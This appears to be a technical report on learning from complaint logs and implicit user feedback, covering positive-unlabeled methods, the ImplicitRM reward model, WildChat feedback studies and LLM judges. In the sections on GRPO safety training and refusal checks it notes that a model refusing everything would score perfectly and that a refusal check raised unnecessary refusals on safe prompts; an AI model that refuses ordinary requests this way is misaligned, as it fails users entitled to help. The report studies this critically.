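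The wrong share probably did so little harm partly because the demonstrations were a random sample of the successful episodes, so SCAR held by design. Doubling the share then roughly doubles each estimated chance of success, up to a limit of 1, and mostly leaves the order of situations unchanged. Complaints are rarely such a random sample. The robotics researchers could also compare their results with the simulator's true reward, but a log of complaints has no equivalent.

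## Experiments that hide known verdicts

An operator can't use a complaint log to check a correction, because the log lacks the silent users' verdicts. Researchers instead start with fully labeled data. They hide all the negative labels and some of the positive ones, train a method on the resulting data, and compare its predictions with the original labels. *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers* (2022) recommends testing a method this way before applying it to data whose labels are actually missing.

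These experiments show how well a method works when labels go missing in a particular way. They can't show how real users behave, because the researchers choose the rule for hiding labels. Studying real behaviour requires verdicts from real users and a record of what those users did. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) uses both for 695 pairs of answers. Models given only the text predicted which answer a user preferred with 53% to 55% accuracy, barely better than chance. Adding signals from the users' behaviour, especially mouse movements, improved the predictions considerably.

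### Marks that depend on known features

Bekker and colleagues hid labels in eight public datasets, the smallest with 683 breast-cancer cases and the largest with about 581,000 patches of forest. Between 11% and 55% of the examples were positive. The researchers added artificial yes-or-no features to every example and let these control the marking. In the version with four such features, a positive example with j "yes" values received a mark with probability

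**e = 0.2 × 4^(j/4)**

The five possible propensities were therefore 0.20, 0.28, 0.40, 0.57 and 0.80. The researchers split each dataset into training and test data in five ways and drew the marks five times for each split, which gave 25 runs per dataset.

They specified which features controlled the marking for SAR-EM, their algorithm for estimating failure and complaining together. They compared it with two SCAR corrections, based on the KM2 and TIcE estimates of π, and with the naive rule, which treats every unmarked example as negative, as the silence-as-approval rule does. Across the eight datasets, SAR-EM had a significantly better AUC than all three.

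The paper also describes SAR-EM's propensity estimates as very accurate, with a mean squared error below 0.1 on every dataset but one. Guessing 0.5 for every example would also meet that threshold. Every true propensity was between 0.2 and 0.8, so the guess would be off by at most 0.3, and the mean squared error would be at most 0.09. Many of the reported errors were close to zero, which is better evidence of accuracy.

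The naive rule sometimes beat the SCAR corrections. Bekker and colleagues explain that a SCAR correction is meant to classify the right share of examples as positive. If it picks the wrong ones, it produces both false alarms and misses, while the naive rule, which classifies fewer examples as positive, produces only misses. Suppose 1,000 conversations are of three kinds, and dissatisfied users complain 10% of the time about advice and 70% of the time about code.

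| Kind of conversation | Number | Dissatisfied | Complaints | Dissatisfaction estimated under SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 200 | 180 (90%) | 18 (9%) | 32% |
| Code | 200 | 80 (40%) | 56 (28%) | 98% |
| Translation | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

An operator wants to flag the kinds of conversation that leave more than half of users dissatisfied. The SCAR correction, even with the right value of c (74 complaints from 260 dissatisfied users, or 0.28), flags code conversations. It wrongly flags the 120 satisfied code users and misses the 180 dissatisfied advice users, for 300 errors. The naive rule flags nothing and makes 260 errors. With the right propensity for each kind of conversation, the operator would flag advice and make 100 errors.

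SAR-EM's success here may not carry over to chat logs. Without a list of the features that control marking, it did little better than chance in Weng and Engelhard's simulated patient records.

### Testing whether complaints are a random sample

An operator who could tell from the log whether SCAR holds would know which kind of correction to use. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, propose a test based on the fact that under SCAR, marked examples have the same distribution of features as all positive examples. For a log of 1,000 conversations with 60 complaints and π = 30%, the test works as follows:

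1. Train a classifier to tell complaints from silent conversations.
2. Add the 240 silent conversations with the highest scores to the 60 complaints. These 300 conversations stand in for all the dissatisfied users.
3. Mark each of the 300 at random with probability 0.2, and measure how much the features of the marked group differ from those of all 300. Repeat this 300 times.
4. Measure the same difference for the real complaints. If it is larger than in more than 95% of the random draws, reject SCAR.

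The researchers tried four ways of measuring the difference and recommend the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, summed over all features. In trials on seven real datasets where SCAR was true, the test using this statistic rejected SCAR no more than 5% of the time, as intended. Two of the other measures wrongly rejected SCAR too often on some datasets, and one of them did so every time on a dataset of banknotes.

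The test was less reliable at finding violations. When the chance of a mark depended strongly on a single feature, the recommended version detected the dependence in 57% to 100% of trials, depending on the dataset. In another series, the examples that looked most clearly positive were the most likely to receive a mark. On a dataset of image segments, the test detected this dependence in 30% of trials when it was strong and in 6% when it was weaker, barely above the false alarm rate. A log can therefore pass the test even though some dissatisfied users are much more likely to complain than others.

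Step 2 requires the class prior π, which the operator doesn't know. Teisseyre and colleagues found that setting π too high often pushed the false-alarm rate above 5%, while setting it too low did less harm. The log of empty replies, summaries and translations from an earlier section shows why. SCAR holds in that log. If the operator believes that π is 40% when it is actually 30%, step 2 adds 340 silent conversations, and the stand-in group consists of 100 empty replies and 300 summaries. Empty replies make up a quarter of this group but a third of the complaints, so the complaints look unrepresentative. With enough data, the test would reject SCAR even though it is true.

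Such an overestimate is likely in practice, because the estimators of π described earlier give values that are too high unless some kind of conversation fails every user. They also assume SCAR, so an operator using one would rely on the assumption under test. Teisseyre and colleagues acknowledge that estimating π without SCAR needs other assumptions.

Even with the right π, the stand-in group may contain many satisfied users. The researchers prove a lower bound on the chance that every conversation added in step 2 is truly positive, under a condition on how well the classes separate. In their example of 100 cases, with π = 20% and c = 0.8, the step adds four cases and the bound is 0.887. They note that the bound becomes weak when π is large and c is small. For the log of 1,000 conversations above, the bound is less than one in a trillion, so it offers no assurance that the test works there,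 although the test still may.

### The cost of allowing for uneven complaining

An operator who is unsure whether SCAR holds could use a SAR method, since SCAR is a special case of SAR. Teisseyre and colleagues measured how much performance this loses when SCAR does hold and half of the positives are marked. They compared dividing by TIcE's estimate of c with LBE, a SAR method that, like SAR-EM, alternates between modeling the class and modeling the marking.

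| Dataset | Accuracy of SCAR method | Accuracy of SAR method |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 96.9% | 95.4% |
| Breast cancer (Wdbc) | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Banknotes | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Image segments | 97.2% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 81.0% | 71.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 72.6% | 71.2% |
| Clothing photographs | 82.4% | 81.6% |

The SAR method lost 9 points on CIFAR-10 but was within 2 points of the SCAR method on the other six datasets, and it did better on two of them. It also took between 3 and 14 times as long to train. Teisseyre and colleagues consider it worse to miss a violation of SCAR than to suspect one wrongly, because SAR methods remain valid under SCAR but not the other way round. Their figures mostly support this. For complaint logs, a more serious drawback of SAR methods is that they may confuse failing with complaining. This comparison used a marking rate of one half,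 so it doesn't measure how often that happens when complaints are rare.

### Choosing models with labels that should be hidden

Researchers usually choose a method's settings, such as the learning rate and the number of training rounds, by training several versions and keeping the one that does best on held-out validation data. In the 2025 benchmark that also exposed the one-sample problem, Wang, Wu and colleagues point out that many PU papers use validation data with all the true labels, including negatives. A team with only a complaint log couldn't do this, because it has no verdicts from satisfied users. If it had them, it could also use them for training.

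Wang, Wu and colleagues tested 17 PU methods on photographs, digits and letters, and chose the settings in three ways. One used the true accuracy on validation data. The second used the substitute for the AUC described earlier, and the third used a substitute for accuracy that needs only marks and π:

**proxy accuracy = 2π · (share of complaints flagged) + (share of all conversations not flagged)**

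Under SCAR, this proxy equals the true accuracy plus π, on average. Suppose π = 30% and a classifier flags 45 of 60 complaints and 300 of 1,000 conversations. The proxy is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.7 = 1.15, so the estimated accuracy is 1.15 − 0.30 = 0.85, or 85%. Counting the errors gives the same result. The classifier catches 75% of complaints, so it should also catch 75% of the 300 dissatisfied users, or 225. It then misses 75 dissatisfied users, and its other 75 flags are false alarms, for a total of 150 errors in 1,000 conversations.

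Methods looked better when their settings were chosen with the hidden labels instead of the proxy. The median method's accuracy was 1.3 points higher on a task built from CIFAR-10 and 2.6 points higher on one built from ImageNette, a set of larger photographs. The gap was far larger for a few methods. Holistic-PU, which tracks how predictions change during training, reached 81.8% on the CIFAR-10 task with the hidden labels but only 50.2% with the proxy, no better than guessing.

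The choice can also reverse the ranking of two methods. On the ImageNette task, a variant of the non-negative method scored 79.4% and LBE 79.2% when the researchers used the true labels. With the proxy, the variant scored 75.7% and LBE 78.5%. No method was best on every dataset and measure, and some of the early, simple methods did well.

The substitute for the AUC doesn't need π, and on the CIFAR-10 task, choosing models with it sometimes gave a better true AUC than choosing them with the hidden labels. But a good ranking doesn't guarantee a sensible threshold. VPU, one of the methods chosen this way, had an AUC of 0.93 but an accuracy of only 66%. Both substitutes rely on SCAR. If coding users complain more readily than others, both will give higher scores to classifiers that are good at finding coding failures.

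A second benchmark, *PU-Bench* (Chen and colleagues, 2026), still used true labels for validation, according to Wang, Wu and colleagues. Operators can therefore expect lower accuracy on their own logs than many papers report, even if the assumptions about marking hold.

### ImplicitRM and its four groups

The experiments described so far all used standard classification data. In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Wang and colleagues applied the same design to reward models for language models. Their method, ImplicitRM, starts from a log of which responses users copied. It divides the responses into four groups according to whether the user liked the response and whether the user was inclined to act on that. Every copied response belongs to the "liked, active" group, and responses in the other three groups all appear in the log as uncopied.

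ImplicitRM trains two estimators. One, written here as â(x), gives the chance that the user liked the response and later serves as the reward model. The other, t̂(x), gives the chance that the user was disposed to act. For a response that nobody copied, the chances of the three remaining groups are

**liked, passive: â(1 − t̂) / (1 − ât̂)**

**disliked, active: (1 − â)t̂ / (1 − ât̂)**

**disliked, passive: (1 − â)(1 − t̂) / (1 − ât̂)**

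apart from a small constant that the researchers add to each numerator. Writing LA, LP, DA and DP for the probabilities of the four groups (liked or disliked, active or passive), the losses for n responses are

**preference loss = −(1/n) · Σ [ (LA + LP) · ln â + (DA + DP) · ln(1 − â) ]**

**action loss = −(1/n) · Σ [ (LA + DA) · ln t̂ + (LP + DP) · ln(1 − t̂) ]**

At each training step, the algorithm computes the group probabilities from the current estimators, treats them as fixed, and adjusts both estimators to reduce their losses. This closely resembles SAR-EM, but t̂ can use every feature that â uses.

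Wang and colleagues prove that the preference loss is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct. In that case, LA + LP is the true chance that the user liked the response given what the log shows, and averaging it over copied and uncopied responses gives the true chance given the response alone. But computing correct group probabilities requires already knowing the true â and t̂. The theorem does not establish whether training from a wrong starting point leads to the right answer.

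### Which estimator is the reward model?

Swapping the two estimators, â and t̂, leaves the formulas the same. The swap turns the "liked, passive" probability into the "disliked, active" one and leaves the other two groups unchanged. The preference loss then becomes the action loss, term for term. The table shows the result for the copying log from the start of the report, in which 700 of 1,000 users liked the response and a fifth of those copied it.

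| Group | Share of 860 uncopied responses if â = 0.7 and t̂ = 0.2 | Share if â = 0.2 and t̂ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Liked, passive | 65% | 7% |
| Disliked, active | 7% | 65% |
| Disliked, passive | 28% | 28% |

Both solutions predict exactly 140 copies, and further training would change neither. In the first, 70% of users liked the response, compared with 20% in the second.

The double logistic model had the same problem, but Furmańczyk and colleagues used a condition on the coefficients to tell the two functions apart. ImplicitRM has no such rule. Its two estimators are small networks of the same shape on top of the same frozen language model, so only their random starting values distinguish them. Wang and colleagues also leave out Bekker and colleagues' assumption that only certain features affect whether a user acts.

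Errors other than swapping are also possible. If both networks started with identical values, they would receive identical updates, stay identical, and each end up at the square root of the copying rate, which is 0.37 in the example. Another solution sets â to 1 everywhere and t̂ to the copying rate. This implies that every user liked every response, yet its preference loss is essentially zero, the lowest possible value, so a low loss is no evidence that the reward model is right.

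### How the labels were hidden

Wang and colleagues designed ImplicitRM for logs in which some responses are more likely than others to draw a reaction. In their example, users copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy anything from a casual conversation, however much they liked it. To test the method, they took three public datasets of rated responses and split the ratings at the median into liked and disliked. HelpSteer has about 37,000 responses rated for helpfulness. UltraFeedback has responses to about 64,000 prompts, rated by GPT-4. PKU-SafeRLHF has more than 30,000 dialogues rated for harmfulness.

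Under the rule for hiding labels, given in an appendix, a simulated user acts with probability 0.5^(1 − Y*), where Y* is 1 for a liked response and 0 for a disliked one. The probability is therefore 1 for liked responses and 0.5 for disliked ones, but the 0.5 has no effect on the data because nobody copies a response they dislike. This rule alone would produce a log containing a copy of every liked response. The researchers then removed copies at random until the share of liked responses with a copy reached a chosen level, α.

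If the random removal was uniform, as the description suggests, every liked response was equally likely to keep its mark, which is SCAR with c = α. Factual answers and casual conversation then had the same propensity, so the experiments don't test ImplicitRM on the problem it is meant to solve.

The paper says that standard PU methods can't handle its setting because they assume every unmarked response is equally likely to be a hidden positive. But SCAR methods assume only a constant propensity, which was true in these experiments, and even under SCAR an unmarked response is more likely to be a hidden positive when y is higher. The non-negative method should have worked well here if it had the right class prior and the right pool of unmarked examples.

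### Results on the reward model

The main results use R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from predicting the overall average for every response. Perfect predictions have an R² of 1, and always predicting the overall average gives 0.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive rule | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Unbiased PU risk | 0.255 | 0.456 | 0.604 |
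| Non-negative PU risk | 0.279 | 0.467 | 0.647 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three datasets, but the lowest average absolute error only on PKU-SafeRLHF. On HelpSteer, four of the 15 alternatives had a lower R² than the naive rule, which again shows that a badly matched correction can be worse than none. The comparison leaves out *CausalRM* (2026), a companion paper by several of the same researchers on learning rewards from observational user feedback. It also leaves out a reward model trained on all the true labels, so we can't tell how much of the performance lost by hiding labels ImplicitRM recovered.

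By default, the estimators ran on a published reward model, whose internal representation probably already separated good responses from bad ones. But the improvement did not depend on this. With Qwen3-8B, a general language model, R² on PKU-SafeRLHF rose from 0.479 under the naive rule to 0.755.

R² understates how useful the naive rule is for training. Under SCAR, the naive rule ranks responses correctly, but its estimates are too low by the factor α, which lowers its R². Suppose half of all responses are liked and the features separate the two halves perfectly. The next table gives the R² of a perfectly fitted naive model and of the useless solution in which both ImplicitRM estimators equal the square root of the copying rate.

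| Share of liked responses with a mark (α) | Naive rule | Both estimators equal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Both models rank every liked response above every disliked one in all three rows. The second has a much higher R² when marks are rare, even though it doesn't distinguish liking from acting. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern on UltraFeedback, where ImplicitRM's lead over the naive rule was about 0.65 at α = 0.1 and 0.10 at α = 0.9. They attribute the narrowing to fewer false negatives. The example shows that a method can greatly improve R² without separating the two functions, though it doesn't prove that ImplicitRM found the useless solution. Correlations between t̂ and the true propensity would be better evidence, but the paper doesn't report any.

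A further doubt comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues set the "liked, passive" probability to zero and rescaled the other probabilities, to see how much the hidden positives matter. Every uncopied response then counts as disliked with a total weight of 1, so the preference loss equals the naive rule's loss. The two versions should give the same reward model, apart from chance and training settings. But the modified ImplicitRM has a reported R² of 0.244 on HelpSteer, compared with 0.118 for the naive rule, 0.446 compared with 0.146 on UltraFeedback, and 0.685 compared with 0.554 on PKU-SafeRLHF. On each dataset, this gap between two versions of the same loss is more than half of the full ImplicitRM's lead over the naive rule.

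In another version, the researchers froze t̂, and R² on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.787 to 0.646. They conclude that propensities differ between responses. But their rule for hiding labels gave every liked response the same propensity, so differing propensities can't explain the drop. A frozen estimator may do badly because it is fixed at the wrong value, as a SCAR correction does with the wrong c.

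The lead over the PU methods is also hard to interpret. The non-negative and unbiased methods assume two samples, but these experiments used one. Wang, Wu and colleagues found in their tests that this mismatch reduced both methods' accuracy. The ImplicitRM paper doesn't mention their fix for the mismatch, the class prior used for these methods, or whether the data used to decide when to stop training had true labels.

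### Training a language model on the rewards

Wang and colleagues then used several of the reward models to train two language models to be safer. The training ran for 20 steps and used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt (here, four). DeepSeek-V3.2, another language model, judged whether the trained models' answers to harmful requests were safe. The table shows the share of safe answers on three sets of such requests.

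| Trained model | Reward model | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Naive rule | 83.8% | 90.1% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SelectMix | 90.3% | 94.4% | 84.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ImplicitRM | 92.6% | 97.1% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | Naive rule | 90.8% | 92.2% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | SelectMix | 95.8% | 95.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | ImplicitRM | 98.2% | 98.7% | 89.7% |

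(SelectMix is a method for learning from data with wrong labels.)

ImplicitRM led in all six comparisons, so its advantage was not limited to R², but the correction for hidden positives probably does not fully explain this. Standard GRPO subtracts the average reward of the responses to a prompt and divides by their spread, so multiplying every reward by the same constant does not change the result. Under SCAR, a well-fitted naive model differs from the true preference only by a constant factor, so it should lead to the same training. The gap in safety must therefore have another cause, such as differences in how well each reward model was fitted.

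The safety scores are also weak evidence of whether users would like the trained models. The judge's instructions count a refusal as safe, and the prompts were harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Once deployed, such a model would fail many users with ordinary requests, and a log of copied responses would not show that it had failed the ones who closed the window without comment.

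## What real chat logs contain

The examples so far assumed that a log shows which users complained. Real logs contain only messages, and someone has to decide which ones are complaints. Two teams did this for the same public collection of conversations and got complaint rates that differ by a factor of about five.

WildChat is a collection of conversations that users shared in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. Peng and colleagues sampled 10,000 responses from it and had gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, classify the user message that followed each one. About 82% of the messages were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. The researchers then read 200 of the messages themselves. About 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the response, and the rest were relevant follow-up questions.

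These neutral messages are a form of silence because the user gives no verdict on the answer. A new request is weak evidence of satisfaction, since users may move on because the answer was good or because another attempt seems pointless. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which dissatisfied users tended to change the subject.

### From neutral to positive

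To make training data for their reward model, WildReward, Peng and colleagues ran a second classification with five levels of satisfaction. They instructed the classifier to use only strong evidence from the user's message, unless the message was unclear. In that case, it could judge the response directly, marking it as positive if it was objectively good and as rejected if it was wrong or unsafe. Training treats the resulting label as the user's opinion, even though it came from the classifier's own assessment.

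The researchers relabeled another 12,310 neutral cases as positive because a similar message with positive feedback appeared within two turns. They checked 20 of these cases and found that 90% supported the change. They do not describe an equivalent step for neutral cases near complaints. They dropped the remaining neutral cases, which left about 186,000 examples.

The relabeled cases enlarged the positive group by 29%, so it must have grown from about 42,000 to 55,000 examples, which is three in ten of the training examples. In the sample of 10,000, only one in 18 clear verdicts was positive. Most of the positive examples therefore probably don't come from users who expressed thanks or approval, and a satisfaction rate calculated from this dataset would largely reflect the researchers' labeling rules.

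### Feedback in nearly every reply

Liu and colleagues read whole conversations and annotated every user message after the first. They found feedback, nearly all of it negative, in 30 of 34 second messages from WildChat (88%). In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a website where people compare language models, they found it in 43 of 74 (58%). Chance can't explain the gap between 88% and Peng and colleagues' 18%, because even with only 34 messages, we can be 95% confident that the rate is above 70%.

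The two teams define feedback differently. Liu and colleagues count a request for something the answer left out, such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", as negative feedback. Peng and colleagues told their classifier to treat a follow-up question as neutral unless it clearly showed approval or displeasure. But follow-up questions were only 14% of the neutral messages, or about 11% of all messages. Counting them all as feedback would raise the rate from 18% to about 30%. To reach 88%, most of the "new requests" would have to be feedback too. The two teams must therefore have distinguished new requests from rephrased ones very differently, or studied very different conversations.

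The studies sampled different kinds of conversations. Liu and colleagues took their LMSYS conversations from an earlier dataset that contained only conversations with feedback, so the 58% figure is weak evidence about LMSYS as a whole. They chose the WildChat conversations at random, but these were long, averaging 5.3 annotated follow-up messages. Peng and colleagues removed requests that needed images, tools or outside documents, and requests of fewer than five words. The word limit excludes responses to curt complaints, after which users may be especially likely to complain again.

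For a third count, in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) had a language model classify 177,692 replies from US users of WildChat. Conversations in their sample averaged 3.3 replies. Of the replies to a claim or recommendation that the user could check, 25.2% asked for confirmation or disputed the answer. These made up about 17% of all replies, the same as Peng and colleagues' negative share. The match is partly a coincidence, because a satisfied user may also ask "Are you sure?" A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the model's positive classifications, but nobody measured how many objections the model missed. Biswas and Lin define "accepting" as continuing without a visible objection, whether or not the user agreed.

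These differences affect any estimate of c. Suppose a survey finds that 40% of users who replied were dissatisfied. If 17% complained, c is 0.17/0.40, or 0.43. If 88% complained, c would be 2.2. Since c can't exceed 1, many of the complaints would have to come from satisfied users. An operator can therefore combine c from one study with the complaint rate from another only if both use the same definition of a complaint, the same detection method and the same kind of conversation.

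### Good, bad and unknown

OpenAI has a much larger log. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations with an automated pipeline. According to Solveo's summary of the study, *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*, the pipeline used the user's next message to label each interaction as good, bad or unknown. Good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025.

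This ratio leaves out the unknown cases, so it has the same weakness as a reward model that compares complaints with praise. Even with the same share of dissatisfied users, the ratio would have risen from 3 to 4 if their willingness to complain had fallen by a quarter relative to satisfied users' willingness to show approval. Comparisons between topics have the same problem. The ratio was 2.7 for technical help and over 7 for self-expression, but code that fails to run is easier to object to than an unhelpful reply to a personal message.

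Peng and colleagues found 17 negative messages for every positive one, while OpenAI found four good interactions for every bad one. Differences between users are unlikely to explain this gap, so OpenAI's classifier probably counted as good many messages that Peng and colleagues' classifier would have called neutral. People also disagree about these labels. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on the methods of OpenAI's study, reports that human annotators who rated interaction quality in WildChat conversations had a kappa of only 0.13. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. Liu and colleagues reached 0.70 when deciding whether a message contained feedback, but they worked from shared guidelines.

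Annotators who follow the same guidelines can agree on a label without knowing what the user thought. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of programmers' chats, annotators chose "Cannot Judge" when a programmer pasted a new error message without comment, but "Unsatisfied" if the assistant's last suggestion had directly caused the error. The same message can therefore get either label, depending on whether the annotator can trace the cause of the error.

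### The response nobody answered

All these methods need the user's next message, but no message follows the last response in a conversation, whether the user gave up or got what they needed. Biswas and Lin exclude responses the user didn't reply to. Their WildChat sample has 53,160 conversations, so if each ended with an assistant response, they left out 23% of the responses in those conversations. They also left out every conversation that consisted of a single question and answer.

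Excluding these responses can bias the result in either direction. Suppose 1,000 users each receive an answer.

| What the user did next | Dissatisfied | Satisfied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complained | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Made another request | 40 | 400 | 440 |
| Left | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Of the 500 users who replied, 100 were dissatisfied, and 60 of those complained. An operator who studies only replies and knows that 60% of the dissatisfied users in this group complained (c = 0.6) will correctly estimate that 20% of the group was dissatisfied. But 40% of the users who left were dissatisfied, so the rate for all users is 30%. If 600 satisfied users had left instead of 300, only 200 users would have replied, half of them dissatisfied. The same method would then give 50%, although the rate for all users would still be 30%.

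If the data include unanswered responses, the complaint propensity e must account for dissatisfied users who leave without replying. Here a third of dissatisfied users reply and 60% of those complain, so e = 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.2.

Adding "last response" to the recorded features doesn't solve this. The propensity is zero for last responses, so the log doesn't show how many of them failed. Whether a response is the last also depends partly on what the user thought of it, and a reward model has to score a response before anyone knows whether the user will reply.

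### Missed complaints and false alarms

Even when a user complains, software has to recognise the complaint. The GPT-4o-mini detector that Liu and colleagues tested found 36% of complaints. If one dissatisfied user in five complains, detection at that rate reduces the label frequency from 0.2 to 0.2 × 0.36 ≈ 0.07.

False alarms break the condition that satisfied users never produce a complaint. If f is the chance that the software flags a satisfied user, and e is the chance that it flags a dissatisfied one, the identity s = ey becomes

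**s(x) = e(x) · y(x) + f(x) · (1 − y(x))**

The next table applies both errors to the running example of 1,000 conversations with 300 dissatisfied users. A false-alarm rate of 2% wrongly flags 14 of the 700 satisfied users, so about 61% of all flags are correct, as in Liu and colleagues' test.

| | All complaints found | 36% found | 36% found, with false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 60 | 22 | 36 |
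| Apparent approval | 94% | 98% | 96% |
| Dissatisfaction estimated with c = 0.2 | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Dissatisfaction estimated with c = 0.072 | – | 30% | 49% |

An operator who corrects for missed complaints but not for false alarms overestimates dissatisfaction by 19 points. The correction counts each flag as about 14 dissatisfied users (1/0.072), so the 14 false alarms inflate the estimate by 194 users.

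If dissatisfied users flag conversations at a constant rate e, and satisfied users at a lower constant rate f, then flag rates still correctly rank kinds of conversation by how often they dissatisfy users. The operator can also calculate the dissatisfaction rate y for each kind from its flag rate s, as y = (s − f)/(e − f), but this requires e and f, which aren't in the log. The operator could measure e from a kind of conversation that fails every user, and f from one that satisfies every user.

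The example may overstate how well the detector works. Liu and colleagues' annotators found feedback in 271 follow-up messages, which is 83% of the messages in their turn-by-turn counts and 63% of the larger total they give for annotated messages. At either rate, flagging messages at random would have been right at least as often as the detector, whose flags were right 61% of the time. In a log where complaints are rarer, an even smaller share of its flags might be right. The detector's recall also depends on the data. It was 36% on this test but 69% on an easier one, which used short excerpts ending in a message with feedback.

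The detector's accuracy also varied with the type of feedback. If a detector catches "that's wrong" more often than a rephrased request, responses on topics where users tend to rephrase will seem better than they are. SCAR would then be false for the recorded complaints even if all dissatisfied users were equally likely to complain.

A better model would not solve the problem if users' messages show no sign of dissatisfaction. Saito and colleagues used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the responses that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% came right after such a response. The researchers used GPT-5.1, a much later model than GPT-4o-mini, to identify these messages. They measured its performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages the share of flags that are correct across flagging thresholds. Random guessing would score 17.8%, and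 GPT-5.1 scored 25.9%. The best of the other methods, which included small models trained on the users' labels, reached about 33%. Some dissatisfied messages were obvious, such as "SHORTER", but many must have looked like ordinary replies.

### Objections to justified refusals

A complaint about a justified refusal accurately shows that the user disapproved, but it is a false alarm if the developer defines a failure as a response that was wrong to give.

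Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to look for such cases among the negative labels, and it corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the final dataset. They then trained versions of their smaller reward model without this check, without relabeling neutral cases, or without either. They tested each version on choosing between a refusal and an answer.

| Training data | Prefers refusal to sensitive prompts | Prefers answer to safe prompts |
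|---|---|---|
| Both steps | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| No refusal check | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| No relabeling of neutral cases | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Neither step | 39.7% | 95.5% |

Without the check, the reward model scored answering above refusing on almost every safe prompt and on 71.5% of the sensitive ones. With it, the model scored the refusal higher more often in both groups, including on 28% of the safe prompts. The check raised the average of the two scores from 63% to 81%, but also led to more unnecessary refusals. Relabeling neutral cases, which had nothing to do with refusals, also moved the first score by 22 points. Accuracy on chat, mathematics and code changed by less than 2.5 points throughout. The paper gives only one result per version, so chance may explain part of the differences, but how a reward model scores refusals evidently depends on a very small part of the log.

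Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of responses in these logs, and that the rate did not differ meaningfully between responses that drew complaints and those that didn't. Most complaints therefore have causes other than refusals. Praise can also be misleading, because some users praised a model for complying with a harmful request.

### Asking a model to judge the silent cases

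A complaint can also be about something only that user wanted. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. They extracted negative feedback from real conversations and used a model to classify whether each piece should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The model classified 47.9% that way, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its classifications.

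The other half can still help estimate y(x), the share of users whom a response fails. If one in twenty users who ask for a pasta recipe wants a vegan one, the ordinary recipe fails 5% of users for that reason, but one vegan's complaint doesn't prove that the recipe is bad.

Since most users say nothing, a developer might ask a strong model to judge the silent conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' main experiment suggests that such a judge would miss many of the faults that users notice. They had models revise responses that users had complained about, with and without seeing the complaint. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the fault in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two revisions. When only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the fault, Gemini 3.1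 Pro preferred that revision 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B.

A model also decided which revisions had fixed the fault, and on these real conversations it agreed only weakly with a human (kappa 0.24). The researchers therefore repeated the test with faults they had planted in good answers, where agreement was much better (0.81). The judge now chose the repaired answer 55% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 81% for Qwen3-8B. It made almost no errors when comparing an original answer with a copy that differed only in the planted fault, but it did make errors when the answers also differed in other ways. The researchers found signs that it favoured changes of style.

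The judge's errors also followed a pattern. As the judge, Gemini 3 Flash was right in 88% of cases where it could have fixed the fault without the user's complaint, but in only 72% of cases where it needed the complaint. It was therefore worse at recognising the faults it couldn't correct by itself, which are the ones a developer most needs users to report.

Saito and colleagues' data support the same conclusion. When GPT-5.1 was given only the response, as it would be in a silent conversation, it scored 20.3%, barely above the 17.8% expected from guessing. A small model trained on the users' own labels reached 32% from the response alone, but messages from the same conversation could appear in both its training and test data, which may have raised its score.

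Suppose a judge recognises half of the 240 failures that users in the running example didn't report, with no false alarms. The share of failures among the supposed successes falls from 25.5%, when all silence counts as approval, to 15% (120 of 820). But the remaining failures are the kinds that the judge can't detect, and a reward model trained on its labels will learn to score them as good answers. The operator would also count 180 dissatisfied users instead of 300 and conclude that c is 0.33 instead of 0.2. To correct that estimate, the operator needs verdicts from the silent users themselves.

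## Studies that measured what silent customers thought

A complaint log gives the operator the complaint rate, but not the share of users who are dissatisfied or the share of dissatisfied users who complain (c). Information from outside the log can supply either one. In the running example, the operator could ask 200 randomly chosen silent users for their verdict. If 51 of them (25.5%) were dissatisfied, then about 240 of all 940 silent users were. Adding the 60 users who complained gives about 300 dissatisfied users, so c is about 60/300, or 0.2. Allowing for sampling error, c would be between about 0.17 and 0.25, whereas the complaint rate alone allows anything from 0.06 to 1.

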